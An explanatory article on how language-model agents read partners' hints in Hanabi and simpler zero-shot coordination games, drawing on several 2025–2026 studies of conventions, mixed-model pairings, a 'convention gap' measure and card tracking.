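The literal content of a hint is what it reveals by itself. If a partner hints "1" and points to two cards, those two are 1s and the others aren't. The player can then count the visible cards to work out the exact chance that each card is playable. But hints are scarce and the partner could have given a different one, so the choice of hint is also evidence. Experienced players interpret that choice using conventions such as the "good touch" principle, which is to hint only cards that the team will still play. Under it, a hinted 1 can't belong to a colour whose 1 has already been played.

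### A hint that cost the only life

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) records a game in which this principle misled GPT 5.2, which was playing with Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. The game was a smaller version of Hanabi with three colours, three hint tokens and one life. Each colour had three 1s, two 2s and one 3.

A yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT 5.2 held a second yellow 1, now useless, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1, and had just drawn a playable red 1. Gemini hinted "1", which applied to both cards. Gemini reasoned that GPT had already been told the older card was a 1, so the hint would identify the new one and GPT would play it. GPT instead reasoned that a partner would not hint a card the team had already played, so both cards must be playable. It played the older one, and the team lost its only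 life and scored zero.

Taken literally, the hint was much weaker evidence than GPT assumed. Gemini's hand included two red 1s and two green 1s, and the yellow 1 was on the table. Unless Gemini's fifth card was also a 1, the 1s hidden from GPT were one red, one green and two yellow. Only the red and the green were playable, so each touched card had a 2 in 4 chance of being playable.

| How GPT could interpret the hint | Chance that the older card is playable | Chance that the newer card is playable |
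|---|---|---|
| Literal content only | 50% | 50% |
| Good touch: both cards will be played | 100% | 100% |
| The hint is about the card it newly identifies | 33% | 100% |

The last row shows the interpretation Gemini intended. The hint gave GPT no new information about the older card, so a partner with few tokens must have given it because of the newer one. If the newer card is red or green, the older card could be any of the three remaining 1s, and only one of those is playable.

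The newer card was at least as safe under every interpretation, so GPT could have chosen it without knowing which convention Gemini followed. If GPT trusted only the hint's literal content, it should have played neither card, because a 50% risk of scoring zero was too high. It could have used the one remaining token to tell Gemini about the playable 1s in Gemini's hand.

Gemini could also have prevented the mistake by hinting "red", which would have touched only the new card. Taken literally, that hint is weaker, since only about one in four of the unseen red cards was a 1. But it would have followed good touch and singled out the card Gemini wanted GPT to play.

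### Matched and mixed pairs of models

Hayler and colleagues included Hanabi in a study of zero-shot coordination, in which separately developed agents cooperate with no chance to agree on anything beforehand. They tested it mostly in much simpler games. "Text agents" chose each move from a description of the game, while "code agents" wrote a program in advance that could play either role. The researchers told both kinds of agent in their prompts that they would be paired with independent partners.

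In the simplest game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off for free, or pay 5 points to remove the wall between them. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs 10. (Alice can also end the game for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5.) The light could as easily mean "cat" as "dog". If *p* is the chance that Bob reads it as Alice intends, signalling is worth

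10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points.

Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points, so Alice should signal only if *p* is above 75%. With an unknown partner and no shared convention, *p* is about 50%.

Models often signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that neither meaning was more natural, then used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 interpreted it as "dog". Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast text agents averaged −0.75 points and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents averaged 4.50, both below the guaranteed 5. In a later test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, pairs of the same model averaged 4.5 points and pairs of different models averaged 2.9, but each pairing played only five games.

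GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and the rest of the time it switched on the light, regardless of which animal it saw. It acted as if copies of itself would share a convention, but it didn't have a consistent one.

More reasoning helped some models. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose only from 6% to 11%. More reasoning tended to lower the scores of two smaller models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini, because they wrongly assumed a shared convention more often.

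The effect of mixing models is clearer with the code agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

| Game | A program paired with itself | Separate programs by one model | Programs by different models | Safe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Similar game over ten rounds | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8 |
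| Tiny Hanabi with two equally good codes | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8 |

In Tiny Hanabi, each player holds card 1 or card 2, and the first player's move (A, B or C) can signal which card they hold. In the first version, only one code earns the full 10 points: A for card 2 and C for card 1. Some models used it, while others followed alphabetical order and used A for card 1. In the second version, both codes earn 10, and almost every model chose the alphabetical one. Models can therefore coordinate well when the same solution seems obvious to all of them, but they lose points when they choose an obvious solution over a better one.

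Text agents, though not code agents, also did well in a game where players can work out what a hint means by ordinary reasoning about the player who gave it. One player shows a card from their own hand to indicate a target card in the other player's hand. If the partner had a perfect match for one of the possible targets but showed something unrelated, the target is probably a different card. In 94% of games in the hardest version, text agents gave the hint a person would give.

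A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made text agents remove the wall more often. With it, every pairing of the four models in the later cat-or-dog test scored the safe 5 points, and GPT-5 mini averaged 4.5 to 4.9, depending on its reasoning effort. But in the ten-round game, where players can learn a code from earlier rounds, the same instruction lowered the average score of matched Grok 4.1 Fast agents from 95.8 to 50, because they took the safe option every time and never formed a convention.

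In the three-colour version of Hanabi, no pair came close to the 7.7 points out of 9 that specialised learning agents reach. Most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions, but the instruction did not help. This makes some sense, because Hanabi has no equivalent of removing the wall, and a team that avoids all conventions loses the information that conventions carry.

### Measuring what hints convey beyond their literal content

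Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, looked for this extra information by comparing how often plays failed with how often they would have failed if only the literal content mattered:

convention gap = average literal failure probability − actual failure rate.

Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and at least a 2. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 is playable. If eight unseen cards match the hints and three of them are playable, the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If only 10% of such plays fail, the gap is 52.5 percentage points.

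Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap averages zero if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold, a nonzero average means the partner's choices revealed more. The average doesn't measure how much more, or show that the player understood a convention. One simple program always played a card its partner had just hinted, and it had a gap of 15.5 points because its partner tended to hint playable cards.

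The table covers two-player games. Full and Outer are rule-based programs from a 2017 study. Full chooses hints to prompt a particular action from its partner, while Outer does not.

| Who played the cards | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
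| Rule-based programs with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with a version of Full | 2.0% | 0.6% | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with a version of Full | 21.2% | 22.6% | −1.4 |

People who played with other people gained a lot from the extra information. If they had always played the card with the lowest literal risk, 15.6% of those plays would have failed, about three times as many as actually did. These people probably use conventions more than most players do, since their games come from a website whose community publishes a set of conventions.

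People took similar literal risks with Full and Outer as partners but failed more than twice as often with Outer. The gap between literal risk and failure rate still differed between partners when the researchers compared the same people with both.

Applying a convention that the partner doesn't follow can be worse than ignoring conventions. People sometimes play a card that no hint has touched, perhaps because they infer something from the partner's silence or the timing of an earlier hint. These plays failed 22% of the time with human partners, compared with a literal failure probability of 69%, and 84% of the time with AI partners, compared with a literal probability of 72%. GPT 5.2 made the same kind of mistake when it applied good touch to Gemini's hint.

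The rule-based programs' gap was near zero mainly because 82% of their plays were certain to succeed. A player that takes no risks has a gap of zero whatever its partner's hints mean. The same is true of GPT-5.4 (since replaced), since 96% of its plays were certain to succeed. In 50 games it played 158 cards, while its partner played 391. It may have understood what the hints implied, but it almost never played a card that might fail.

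Only GPT-5.4-mini without written reasoning took many risks. Of its 56 uncertain plays, 77% failed, close to the 72% expected from the literal evidence, so it apparently gained little from the hints beyond their literal content. The models' own choices of hint did carry extra information, however, since Full's plays had a gap of 12 to 38 points with every language model tested.

GPT-5.4's caution and GPT-5.2's risky play are opposite errors, but the models played under different conditions. GPT-5.4's prompt listed the possible identities of every card, which may have encouraged it to wait for proof. Its games also stopped after 30 rounds, so waiting left points unscored. Testing both models with both prompts would show whether the model or the prompt matters more.

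### How much comes down to tracking cards

To use a hint properly, a player has to remember what earlier hints ruled out. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 17 models, all since replaced by newer ones, in teams of two to five. In the "Sherlock" set-up, the game program listed every colour and number each card could still have according to the hints. In the "Mycroft" set-up, agents had to work this out themselves and keep their own notes from turn to turn.

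Four of the strongest models played both with and without the list. Without it, average scores out of 25 fell by about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini, and 3.7 each for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This left Grok-3-mini at 14.9 and o4-mini at 11.3.

Tracking is therefore a limit, but not the only one. Even with the list, the best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. Conventions don't explain all of the remaining gap, because the list left out what the discards revealed and agents also had to plan ahead. Agents also didn't always use the list well. In one test on a single five-player deal, removing a similar list from another prompt raised Grok-3-mini's average slightly, from 14.5 to 15.4.

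Fukushima and colleagues' two-player results suggest how well a team can score with little use of conventions. A rule-based program that plays only cards it can prove are playable averaged 17 points. The researchers also tested a series of agents trained by off-belief learning. The first agent in the series learns to interpret past moves almost literally, and each later one learns to read more into them. The first averaged 21.1 points with a gap of 1.6, and the fifth averaged 24.2 with a gap of 21.7. Reading more into a partner's moves therefore added about 3 points for players that already tracked the cards well. The language models scored below even the nearly literal agent, so most of their shortfall probably has other causes, such as errors in tracking, counting and planning. The comparison is rough, since training also taught the specialised agents when to hint and discard.

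Results from mixed teams support the same conclusion. When Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini agent in a team of o4-mini agents, the team scored between the all-o4-mini and all-Grok teams. If each model had relied heavily on its own conventions, the mixed team should have done worse than both, as often happens with specialised learning agents. These models either gained little from conventions or had learned the same ones from human text.

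Misunderstandings also did less harm in these games than in the one between Gemini and GPT. Teams had three lives, and Ramesh and colleagues let a team that lost all three keep its points. Hayler and colleagues point out that this is more generous than the usual rule, under which the team scores zero.

Models that interpret hints well also tend to score higher. In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 14 older models explain each hint they gave and interpret each hint they received. Another model judged how well the explanations matched. Across models, the score correlated at 0.76 with how accurately players understood their partners' reasons, and at 0.58 with how accurately they predicted a partner's interpretation. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner matters more than predicting one, but with only 14 models the difference could easily be due to chance.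 Stronger models may also be better at both explaining hints and tracking cards, so the correlation doesn't show that understanding hints raised the scores.
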